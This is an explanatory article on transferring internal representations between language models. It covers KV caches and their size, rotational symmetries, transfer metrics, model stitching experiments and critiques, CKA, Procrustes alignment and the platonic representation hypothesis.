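# Transferring internal representations between language models: model stitching, cache translation and error accumulation

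## What a language model stores as it reads, and why another model cannot use it directly

Transferring internal representations between language models means converting the numbers that one model computes while reading a text into a form that a second model, with different weights, can use. The first is called the source model and the second the target model. Ordinarily, two models exchange only text, and the target has to read all of it from the beginning. This takes a lot of computation in systems that switch models mid-conversation. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Kvedaras and Rasymas, 2026) mentions routers that send each turn to a cheaper or a stronger model, and chains of AI agents that pass along one conversation. Researchers also study these conversions because a successful one is evidence about how similar two separately trained networks are.

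### From a prompt to a cache

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kvedaras and Rasymas use the prompt "The access code is 7314", which they count as five tokens. A table inside the model holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every entry in the vocabulary, and the model begins by looking up the vectors of the five tokens. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about eight billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

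From then on, each of the model's 36 layers adds its output to each token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, or hidden state. Within each layer, attention moves information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Both multiply the residual stream by learned matrices to get their input, then add their result back to it.

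For attention, the layer computes three more vectors from each token's activation, called the query, key and value. To update the token "7314", the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including "7314". It scales these scores and uses the softmax function to turn them into positive weights that sum to 1. It then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of "7314". A layer does all this several times in parallel, in separate attention heads. Each head in Qwen3-8B uses vectors of 128 numbers.

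Because a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, later text cannot change the keys and values of "access". The model therefore computes each token's keys and values once at every layer and stores them in the key-value cache, or KV cache. It does not keep the queries or the activations. As Kvedaras and Rasymas point out, the software that serves these models discards hidden states, so a transfer method meant for ordinary serving has to start from the cache.

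Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, divide the work of answering into two phases. In prefill, the model passes the whole prompt through its layers in parallel and fills the cache. The last token's final activation gives a score for every vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into a probability distribution over the next token. In decoding, the model chooses a token, runs that single token through the layers, appends its keys and values to the cache, and repeats. *PrefillShare* (2026) condenses a step of either phase into one equation:

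(y, ΔC) = F(x, C)

Here x is the current input, C the existing cache, y the next token and ΔC the new cache entries. Once decoding begins, the model can use information from the prompt only through C. Replacing C therefore replaces the prompt information available to the model, and cache transfer depends on this.

Two features of modern attention affect what C contains. One is grouped-query attention, which Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) introduced in *GQA* to shrink the cache. In standard multi-head attention, each query head has its own key head and value head, while in grouped-query attention several query heads share one of each. With eight groups, T5-XXL, an older Google model, took 0.28 seconds per sample instead of 1.51, and its average score on seven datasets went from 47.2 to 47.1. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, so four query heads share each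 key-value head.

The other feature is rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer* to give attention information about word order. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) describe the mechanism in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* RoPE divides a key of 128 numbers into 64 pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates each point by an angle equal to the token's position times that pair's speed. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token. Pair k has speed θ^(−2(k−1)/128), where the base θ is a constant that the model's designers choose. Queries are rotated in the same way. When attention compares a query at position i with a key at position j, the two rotations partly cancel, so their positions affect the score only through the distance j − i.

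Values are not rotated. The cache stores keys after rotation (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*), so each cached key combines information about a token with information about its position.

### The size of a cache

The size follows from the shape of the model. Each token leaves one key and one value in every key-value head of every layer, and at the usual precision each number takes 2 bytes. For Qwen3-8B:

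2 × 36 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes per token

The five-token prompt is 23 characters long, and its cache takes 737,280 bytes. A 32,768-token prompt needs a 4.5 GiB cache, which would grow to 18 GiB if each of the 32 query heads had its own keys and values. Li and colleagues put the cache of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at about 40 GiB for a single 128K-token request. Caches are therefore bulky to move, and the reason to move one is to save computation.

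Many of the newest open models no longer store plain keys and values in every layer. Kvedaras and Rasymas surveyed seven model families in November 2026 and found that, within a year, all but Meta's had moved their newest model to other formats, such as compressed vectors or a fixed-size state. Most research on transfer uses the plain key-value cache, which remains the simplest case.

### Why a copied state fails

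Moving a cache does not in itself affect a model's output. When Kvedaras and Rasymas ran their procedure with a model as its own source, its output scores stayed exactly the same. Problems arise when the target has different weights, because a vector has meaning only relative to the matrices that use it.

Suppose a toy model, A, has a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two words, "yes" and "no". It scores each word by taking the dot product of the stream with that word's output vector, which is (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no". After the model reads a question, the stream holds (3, 1), so "yes" scores 3 and "no" scores 1. Softmax then gives "yes" a probability of 88%.

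Model B is model A turned clockwise by 90 degrees, so that every vector (a, b) in A becomes (b, −a) in B. The same question now produces the state (1, −3), and the output vectors are (0, −1) for "yes" and (1, 0) for "no". The scores are again 3 and 1, and the two models give the same output for every input. But if A's state (3, 1) is copied into B, "yes" scores −1 and "no" scores 3, and B answers "no" with a probability of 98%. The states (3, 1) and (1, −3) are perpendicular, so they would look unrelated in a direct comparison. Swapping the coordinates of A's state and then changing the sign of the second before copying it into B restores the original scores.

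*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that one can also rotate the entire residual stream of a real transformer without changing the output, provided one rotates the embedding table, the matrices that write to the stream and those that read from it to match. The normalisation between blocks divides a vector by its length, which rotation does not change, so normalising before or after the rotation gives the same result. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that each transformer block, with suitably adjusted weights, turns a rotated input into an equally rotated output and keeps the same attention scores.

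Rotating the residual stream does not change the cache, because the adjusted key and value matrices undo the rotation before the keys and values are stored. But *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that one can rotate the cached values in any key-value head arbitrarily if the output matrix applies the reverse rotation. A rotation of the keys must be compatible with RoPE, so it can only turn each pair of numbers separately, which leaves 64 free angles for a key of 128 numbers. Two models could therefore produce identical outputs but store different numbers in their caches.

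Exact rotation is an idealisation, because separately trained models do not compute the same function. These proofs do not imply that a rotation, or any other simple map, connects them. Coordinates in trained models are also not wholly arbitrary. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* found that some directions carry special significance, and provisionally attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each dimension separately. A model therefore has preferred axes, but that is no reason to expect axis 17 to mean the same thing in two models.

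Models also differ in the shape of what they store. The dimensions below come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from *Sensitivity-Positional Co-Localization in GQA Transformers* (2026). All five models use heads of 128 numbers, and the last column gives the result of the calculation above.

| Model | Layers | Query heads | Key-value heads | RoPE base | Cache per token (bytes) |
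|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 | 8 | 1,000,000 | 147,456 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32 | 8 | 1,000,000 | 147,456 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 40 | 8 | 1,000,000 | 163,840 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 64 | 8 | 1,000,000 | 262,144 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 8 | 500,000 | 131,072 |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have caches of identical shape, so either model could load the other's cache without an error message, but it could not use it correctly. Transferring a cache from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B also requires deciding which of the 40 source layers correspond to which of the 64 target layers. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B both have activations of 4,096 numbers, but they differ in depth and in RoPE base, so at position 100 the seventeenth pair of numbers in a key has rotated by about 181 degrees in the Qwen model and about 215 degrees in the Llama model.

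Two models' caches may also fail to line up position by position if the models use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Models within a family usually share a tokenizer, but vocabularies differ across families. A second tokenizer might split "7314" in two and produce six tokens from the same prompt, so the source's fifth key would have no single counterpart in the target's cache.

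### Measuring a transfer

Researchers judge a converted state against the native one, which the target computes when it reads the text itself. The most direct measure is R², the share of the variance in the target's states that the map explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the native states from their mean)

A perfect map has an R² of 1, as the 90-degree rotation does in the toy example, even though the raw states look unrelated. A map that always predicts the average scores 0, and a map can score below 0 on unfamiliar text. R² weights errors in all directions equally, but attention is sensitive to errors in some directions and barely affected by errors in others. Heo and colleagues therefore judge a transfer by the target model's accuracy on tasks, not by reconstruction alone.

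Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares outputs instead of states. If p is the target's next-token distribution with its native cache and q its distribution with the translated one, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) · ln[p(w) / q(w)]

where the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and 0 means that the distributions are identical. In the toy example the copied state moved "yes" from 88% to about 2%, a divergence of 3.18 nats.

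Retention is the target's accuracy with a translated cache divided by its accuracy with the native cache. On multiple-choice tests, this makes poor transfers look better than they are. For example, a target that normally scores 80% on four-option questions would still score 25% by guessing if the translated cache were useless, a retention of 31%. Heo and colleagues therefore also report a version that subtracts the chance score from both accuracies before dividing, so that guessing counts as 0%.

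The results also depend on whether the test uses a fixed text or lets the model generate its own. Under teacher forcing, the model is scored on a fixed continuation. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) describes a typical set-up in which the target processes the same continuation twice, once with its native cache and once with the translated one, and the KL divergence is averaged over the tokens. In free-running generation, the model continues from its own output. For example, if the right continuation is "The code is 7314", the target may prefer "7341" when working from a translated cache. Under teacher forcing, this error counts towards the divergence, but the text still contains "7314" when the model predicts what follows. In free-running generation, "7341" enters the text and the cache, and every later token can attend to it.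 A long answer can therefore go wrong even when the divergence under teacher forcing is low.

### Three aims of transfer

Some researchers convert states between models to compare their representations. They fit a map between two models and test how simple it can be and how much it preserves. Model stitching, for example, joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small trained map. The results describe how the two networks relate, but may not help run either of them.

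Cache translation aims to replace the target model's prefill, so that the target continues as though it had read a prompt that only the source has read. It succeeds if the KL divergence is near 0, retention is near 100%, and the translation takes less computation than reading the text again. The standard is the target's own reading of the prompt, which limits what translation can achieve. If a large source model interprets a difficult passage correctly and a small target model would misinterpret it, a perfect translation by this standard reproduces the target's misinterpretation.

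Passing on extra information is a more ambitious goal. In cache fusion, the target builds its own cache and then receives an addition computed from the source's cache, which is meant to help it answer better than it could alone. Kvedaras and Rasymas distinguish methods that fuse caches for communication between agents from methods that replace the prefill. To show that information has crossed, the target must do something in an experiment that it could not do after reading the same text itself. Retention of 100% does not show that the target has learned anything from the source, and a high R² between two models does not establish that one can work from the other's cache.

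## Model stitching: joining half of one network to half of another

In the toy example, swapping the two coordinates of A's state and changing a sign let model B continue from it correctly. Model stitching uses a map of this kind to join the lower layers of one real network to the upper layers of another. A researcher trains only the map and measures how well the hybrid performs. The method comes from research on image classifiers, and most of the debate about what a successful stitch proves is also about them.

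### What a stitch is and why it has to be weak

Let A₁ be the lower layers of the source network A, up to the cut, and B₂ the upper layers of the target network B, after the cut. For an input x, the stitched network computes

F(x) = B₂(s(A₁(x)))

where s is the stitching layer. The weights of A₁ and B₂ stay frozen. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as the loss that remains above B's own when s is as good as possible:

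penalty = min over s in S of L(B₂ ∘ s ∘ A₁) − L(B)

Here L is a loss such as the error rate on test images, and S is the family of maps the researcher allows. If B misclassifies 7% of the images and the best stitched network misclassifies 9%, the penalty is two percentage points. A penalty of zero means that B's upper layers work as well with A's lower layers as with B's own, and a negative penalty means that they work better with A's.

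The penalty depends on which functions S contains. If S contained every function, s could reconstruct the image from A's activations and then apply a copy of B's lower layers to it. The penalty would then be zero for any A that preserved the image, however different its representation. Researchers therefore usually restrict s to linear maps, with or without an added constant. In a convolutional network, where an activation is a grid of positions with a list of channels at each, s is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same matrix at every position and cannot move information between positions. In a transformer, s multiplies every token's activation by the same matrix.

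As in the toy example, even two equivalent networks can fail if joined without a map. Retraining all of B's upper layers, however, allows too much adjustment. When Bansal and colleagues tried this on a 164-layer network, the test could fail to distinguish trained lower layers from random ones.

### The first stitched networks

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers. The target network was AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers and was trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The three source networks were trained on ImageNet, on Places (a collection of scenes), and on a mixture of the two. Lenc and Vedaldi trained each stitching layer on ImageNet labels and measured the percentage of test images that the hybrid network misclassified. AlexNet itself misclassified 43%.

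| Cut after | Source trained on ImageNet | Source trained on Places | Source trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Layer 2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| Layer 3 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| Layer 4 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| Layer 5 | 50 | 65 | 52 |

Without a stitch, the error was above 99%. The first two layers were nearly interchangeable whatever the source network had been trained on, but at the fifth layer, using the Places network raised the error by 22 points. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers compute a generic code for images and later ones become specific to the task.

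Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether every trained network has its own incompatible internal representations, which they called the "snowflakes" view, or whether all successful networks end up with roughly the same ones, the "Anna Karenina" scenario. They began with pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and the six architectures included ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, and a vision transformer. At every layer, the stitched network's error stayed within about three percentage points of the originals'. Stitching networks trained on separate sets of images gave a similar result.

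Bansal and colleagues next varied the training objective. SimCLR, SwAV and DINO are self-supervised methods, which learn a representation from unlabelled images and need labels only for a final linear classifier. They stitched networks trained in these ways into one trained on ImageNet labels throughout, and the penalty was at most about five points. Poor labels also did little harm to early layers. When a network was trained only to tell animals from objects, or with half of its labels randomised, its first half worked about as well for the ten-class task as that of a normally trained network. This was no longer true when all the labels were random.

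Other experiments tested whether more training data or a wider network produces a better version of the same representation. The target network had trained on 10,000 images. Lower layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved it, although there was no guarantee that its upper layers could use them. Lower layers from a network trained on 5,000 images did about as well as the target's own at the first few cuts, but much worse at the middle ones. Lower layers from a wider network also improved a narrower one, but those from a narrower network did not improve a wider one.

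As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched the lower layers of an untrained network to the upper layers of a trained one. If the stitch itself could learn the task, this hybrid should have done well. Its error rose sharply when the cut came late in the network, but only slightly when it came in the first layers. In stitches between two trained networks, enlarging the convolution from 1×1 to as much as 9×9 barely changed the error.

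### Matching activations or matching results

Training the stitch on the final task is only one way to fit it. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, working independently of Bansal's group, compared it with direct matching, which makes the stitch's output as close as possible to the activations that B's own lower layers, B₁, produce for the same input:

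minimise Σ ‖s(A₁(x)) − B₁(x)‖²

For a linear s, this has a closed-form solution by least squares. The fit uses neither labels nor B's upper layers.

They tested both methods on three convolutional architectures, again with pairs that differed in their starting weights. On ResNet-20, a stitch trained on the task loss kept nearly all of the target's accuracy at most layers, and 80% of it at the worst one. Least squares did well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others. A good linear map often existed at those layers, but least squares did not find it because, like R², it weights errors in every direction equally.

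Csiszárik and colleagues started one stitch from the least-squares solution and trained it further on the task loss. The stitched network's output improved while R² fell. Some fall was inevitable because least squares had already maximized R² on the fitted data, but the result shows that the best map for the task can reconstruct the target's activations less accurately than the least-squares map does.

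They then stitched a network to itself, starting from a map that changed nothing, and trained the stitch to lower centred kernel alignment (CKA) while preserving accuracy. This index, from 0 to 1, compares two representations by which inputs each places close together. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for stitches between separately trained ResNets, but accuracy hardly changed. A network can evidently still classify correctly from activations whose geometry differs a good deal from its own.

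### Stitches between distant layers

These experiments joined each layer to its counterpart at the same depth. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, dropped that restriction. They trained 16 small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10, each to more than 90% accuracy. For each of the 256 ordered pairs of networks, they stitched every block of the first into every block of the second. If stitching measures similarity, a layer should fit its counterpart and perhaps the counterpart's neighbours, so the best results should lie along the diagonal of a grid comparing the layers.

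They instead found a bright triangle of high accuracy, near 90%, covering every pair in which the source layer was at the same relative depth as the target layer or later, even if the two were far apart. The output of a late layer in one network could be fed into an early layer of another, where it passed through most of a network's depth a second time. The same triangle appeared between an 18-layer and a 34-layer ResNet. Stitches involving random networks mostly failed, as expected.

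Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. The first was that the networks might either preserve most of an image's detail through all their layers or reduce the image to only its class, in which case a stitch would only have to pass on the class. The second was that the stitch might produce activations unlike any the target normally computes but that still lead to the right answer. They called this the hacking hypothesis and tested it by training a second set of stitches to reproduce the target's activations. The stitches trained on the task usually produced activations less similar to the target's, but the difference was too small and irregular to show whether the hypothesis was correct.

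### From stitchability to similarity

Bansal and colleagues argued that because the stitched network performs well and the stitch is too weak to solve the task itself, the two representations carry the same information in the same form, up to a simple map. Others have since disputed each step of this argument.

#### "The stitched network performs well"

A stitched network is usually judged against the target's own accuracy, but the stitch has had extra training that the target has not. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched a network to itself and its accuracy went up. They also found pairs in which A's lower layers improved B and, at some cuts, B's lower layers improved A. A negative penalty, meaning accuracy above the target's, therefore does not show that the source has a better representation, because each network in such a pair would then have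 a better one than the other.

This weakens any claim that rests on a small negative penalty, but it does not overturn all of Bansal's results. The sources trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images shared one architecture and one kind of stitch, so the extra training cannot explain why they ranked in that order.

A fairer baseline is the target model stitched to itself with the same kind of stitch. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this baseline for large vision models, including Meta's DINOv2, trained on images alone, and Google's SigLIP2, trained on images with text. On a satellite-image task, with the cut after layer 22 of 24, the models stitched to themselves scored 69.9% (DINOv2) and 68.9% (SigLIP2). Stitching DINOv2 into SigLIP2 gave 71.8%, and the reverse gave 72.2%. The stitch was a small two-layer network, which is more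 powerful than a linear map, but the self-stitched models also had one.

These hybrids do perform well by a strict standard, outperforming the target stitched to itself. But as Mai and colleagues point out, a stitch that perfectly reproduced the target's activations would only match that baseline. Exceeding it suggests that the source contributes something the target's lower layers lack. The result is therefore evidence that the two representations are compatible, but also that they differ.

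#### "The stitch is too weak to solve the task"

The random-network control supports this premise only for late layers, because random lower layers also did well at early cuts. Bansal and colleagues inferred that the early layers of a trained network resemble random ones, and CKA measurements supported this. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that the stitch can easily undo a few random layers. Under either explanation, a low penalty at an early cut is poor evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

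A weak stitch can also do more than align representations. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, started from the minimal requirement that, within a single network, each layer should be most similar to itself. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block to every block of the same network. Stitches trained on the task loss identified the right block in 63.75% of cases for the ResNets and 24.17% for the transformers, while direct matching was right every time. Between separately trained transformers, task-loss stitches identified the corresponding block in 10% of cases, compared with 8.3% for a random guess among 12 blocks.

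To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from abnormal ones, then ran it on the stitches' output. For most pairs of layers, the detector could completely separate the stitched activations from the target's own, even though the stitched networks were still highly accurate. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where training had started from the identity map. These results support the hacking hypothesis much more strongly than anything Hernandez's group found. A linear map is too simple to classify images from raw pixels, but it can shift activations into a region that the target never normally uses, where its upper layers happen to give the right answers.

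#### "Therefore the representations carry the same information"

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because A's lower layers may already have solved the task by other means. Smith and colleagues built cases in which they knew what each network relied on. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset so that each digit had its own colour. They trained one network to classify by shape, with colours assigned at random, and another to classify by colour, with digits assigned at random. When they stitched the colour network into the shape network and used images in which both cues agreed, the hybrid was more accurate than the shape network at every cut, which by the usual standard means the two representations were compatible.

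The colour network might still have let the digit's shape through to the target, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a source network on plain patches of colour, which carry no information about shape, and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the stitch on the patches alone. The digit network scored 99% on its own task, and the hybrid scored 100% on the patches at every cut.

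They then tested larger networks, using ResNet-50. Smith and colleagues made the noise in the table below without a network, by drawing one random vector per class and scattering points around it. Stylized ImageNet consists of photographs with misleading textures, so a network has to rely on shape. The middle columns give the percentage of the source's inputs that the hybrid classified correctly. The last column gives the target's accuracy on its own task or, for the Stylized network, on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

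| Source → target | Cut before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the classifier | Target alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) → birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

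Basic linear algebra explains how this can work near the end of a network. Suppose that the source's activations for ten classes form ten tight clusters whose centres are linearly independent. A linear map can send those centres to any ten points, so it can send them to points that the target's classifier assigns to the ten classes, in any order. Smith and colleagues showed that the order can change by stitching a digit classifier to itself with every label moved up by one, so that an image of a 7 had to come out as an 8. This worked too, especially at later layers. Accuracy fell when they spread the noise clusters enough to overlap.

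The random-network control cannot establish whether two networks with equally good class clusters formed them from the same features of the image. An untrained network does not sort its inputs into clusters by class, so its failure at late layers shows only that the stitch cannot create the clusters.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments with patches, noise and birdsong depart from Bansal's procedure, because they train and test the stitch on a different task from the target's. The coloured-digit experiment follows the procedure, but some shape information may have leaked through, so no single experiment avoids both limitations. The table also shows that the problem they identify is worst late in a network. At the first cut, noise reached only 4.8% and ImageNet features only 15.4% on birdsong, though training the stitch for longer might have raised these figures. The critique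 therefore weakens Bansal's finding that networks from different starting weights can be joined at every depth less than it weakens evidence from a single successful stitch just before the classifier. But the general inference from successful stitching to similar representations still fails, because clusters of noise can be stitched successfully even though they contain no information about photographs.

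Successful stitching does not establish the claim about form either. Hernandez's triangle shows one layer of a network fitting many layers of another, and those layers cannot all share its form unless they also share a form with each other. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves a bound on the error of a stitched model in terms of kernel alignment, a measure of similarity related to CKA. The bound implies that similar representations can be stitched with little error, but leaves open whether representations that can be stitched are similar.

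Some arguments for stitching do not depend on that inference. Bansal and colleagues saw it as a strength that stitching disregards whatever is irrelevant to the task. Appending a thousand random numbers to every activation lowers CKA, for example, but a stitch can discard them. Despite their own results, Hernandez and colleagues preferred stitching to geometric measures because a loss of accuracy is easier to interpret than a distance. Both points hold if the question is whether B's upper layers can do a particular job with A's activations. A stitch tests this interchangeability directly, and anyone who wants to run one model on another's states needs to know about it. But interchangeability gives much less support to the Anna Karenina scenario, or to the later platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge towards a shared representation of reality.

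#### What a failed stitch shows

Balogh and Jelasity recommend task-loss stitching as a way to show that two representations differ, but a high penalty can also mean that training missed a good map. When Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitches from 50 random starting points and 50 least-squares ones, some of the random starts got stuck at poor solutions. The accuracy of a stitched network is therefore only a lower bound on what the best stitch could achieve.

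The way a stitch is trained can greatly affect the hybrid's accuracy. Mai and colleagues cut DINOv2 and SigLIP2 after layer 2 and trained the stitch on the task from a random start. The hybrid reached 25.1% accuracy, and the models looked incompatible. Training the same kind of stitch first to reproduce the target model's final features, and then on the task, raised accuracy to 51.7% with the same two frozen networks.

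### Stricter protocols

As a remedy, Balogh and Jelasity propose judging similarity by direct matching, which keeps the stitch's output close to activations that the target produces itself. In their tests, high accuracy went together with normal activations. But direct matching can be too strict a test. Csiszárik's group had found layers where least squares failed even though a better linear map existed.

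It is also not strict enough to meet Smith's objection. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a source network on CIFAR-10 images with added coloured pixels that revealed the class. Without those pixels, the network did barely better than chance. They stitched it into a normally trained network by several methods, including direct matching, and all of them showed high similarity in the deep layers.

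Their explanation is that stitching asks what the target can do with the source's activations and never asks which differences between images the source has discarded. They add that question as follows:

1. For each training image x, they start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels until A's lower layers respond to it almost exactly as they do to x. Call the result x′. To A, the two images are nearly the same.
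2. They run the whole target network B on x′ and train the stitch to reproduce B's response to it.
3. They test the stitched network on ordinary images and measure how often its predictions agree with B's.

If A and B rely on the same features, x′ contains the features B uses, so B responds to x′ much as it does to x, and the stitch learns a useful map. If A relies only on the added pixels, x′ may contain those pixels and otherwise look like noise. B's response to x′ then has little to do with its response to x, so the stitch trains on the wrong answers.

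With this change, agreement between the pixel-reading source and the normal target fell to chance. The overall ranking was plausible: agreement was highest for a network stitched to itself, lower for one with different starting weights, lower still for one trained by self-supervision, and lowest for the pixel-reading network. A stitch trained on the true labels, which never uses B's response to x′, still gave high similarity, which shows that the artificial images had not become useless.

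Ordinary stitching had suggested that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors) work much like networks without that training. The stricter test showed differences between the two kinds, and the most similar pairs were those in which both networks had that training.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and no protocol was best on every architecture. They also had no independent measure of similarity to check theirs against. The evidence for their method comes from examples where the researchers had decided beforehand what each network would rely on, and nobody knows this for two networks trained in the ordinary way.

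## Whether separately trained models arrive at the same representation

Stitching tests whether one network can do a particular job with another's activations. Whether the two have learned the same representation is a broader question, and researchers use it to cover four different claims:

- **Similar geometry:** both models place the same inputs near to, or far from, one another in the same pattern.
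- **Linear mappability:** a matrix fitted on texts that both models have read turns one model's states into good approximations of the other's.
- **Mappability without paired data:** a researcher can find a map from two separate collections of texts, without knowing which state corresponds to which.
- **Interchangeability in use:** the target model can continue from a mapped state as it would from its own.

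If the two models' geometry matched exactly, so that every pair of inputs had the same dot product in both, rotating the source's states would reproduce the target's. Real models match only approximately, and an approximate match can leave out information the target needs.

Suppose two models read four sentences. In both models, the first number of the state depends on the sentence's topic. The second number is much smaller, and in the source model it depends on the sentence's length, while in the target model it depends on whether the sentence is true.

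| Sentence | Source state | Target state |
|---|---|---|
| Geography, true, short | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Geography, false, long | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
| Chemistry, true, long | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |
| Chemistry, false, short | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |

Both models put geography far from chemistry, and their similarity on the most common index is 0.9999 out of 1. The best linear map from source to target has an R² of 0.99. But that map copies the first number and sets the second to zero, because length does not predict truth in these sentences. A target that uses the second number to classify sentences as true or false would do no better than chance.

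### Comparing geometry

The index in this example is CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019 and which some of the stitching studies also used. It gets round the problem that two models' vectors often differ in length. Gemma-2B, for example, has activations of 2,304 numbers and Qwen-1.5B has activations of 1,536, as *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* points out. To compute CKA, a researcher runs both models on the same n inputs and subtracts each model's average state. The dot products between all pairs of states then fill an n × n table for each model, K for one and L for the other, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

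CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Rotating a model's states, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged. The sums depend mostly on directions in which the states vary a lot, which is why the four sentences score so high.

Moschella and colleagues (2022) used the same idea to connect models, in a method called relative representations. They choose a set of anchor inputs and replace each state with the list of its cosines to the anchors' states. In the toy models A and B from the beginning, suppose two anchors have the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) in A, and therefore (0, −1) and (1, 0) in B. A's state (3, 1) has cosines of 0.95 and 0.32 with its anchors, and B's state (1, −3) has the same cosines with its own. An encoder trained on English could therefore supply a decoder trained on French without a stitching layer. But the decoder has to be trained on such lists, so the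 method does not let an existing language model use another's states.

### Fitting a rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that brings one set of points as close as possible to another, by the sum of squared distances. (Reflections also count as rotations here.) *Rotate2Think* (2026) gives the closed-form solution, which Schönemann published in 1966. With an added scale factor s, the map from a source state z is

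ẑ = μ_B + s·R(z − μ_A)

where μ_A and μ_B are the average source and target states. Take three inputs with source states (1, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 4), and target states (3, 2), (3, −2) and (9, 0).

1. Subtract the averages, (2, 2) and (5, 0). The source states become (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (0, 2), and the target states become (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (4, 0).
2. Multiply each centred target state, as a column, by its centred source state, as a row, and add the three results. This gives a matrix M with rows (0, 12) and (−4, 0).
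3. Factor M into U·D·Vᵀ by singular value decomposition, where U and V are rotations and D only stretches. The stretches here are 12 and 4. Dropping D leaves R = UVᵀ, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).
4. Divide the spread of the target states by that of the source states to get s. The squared deviations add up to 32 and 8, so s = √(32/8) = 2.

R turns (a, b) into (b, −a), the same clockwise quarter-turn that separated the two toy models. The map takes the first source state to (5, 0) + 2·(−1, 1) = (3, 2), which is the corresponding target state. The map fits these points exactly, but some error remains with real states.

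A single rotation can greatly improve transfer between real models. *Features of SAEs are universal* describes a test with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into individual features, on models that differed only in their random seed. An autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed the other's activations worse than a constant average would, even though the two models' features seemed to match, with cosines of about 0.9. After a Procrustes rotation, the reconstruction score rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 on Pythia, a family of small open language models.

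### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training objectives, data and types of input differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the paper's analogy, images and captions are the shadows, and models recover the world that produced them.

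In its main test, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared language models with vision models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. For each image, it counted how many of the ten nearest images in the vision model had captions among the ten nearest to that image's caption in the language model. The average share is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Language models that predicted text better scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

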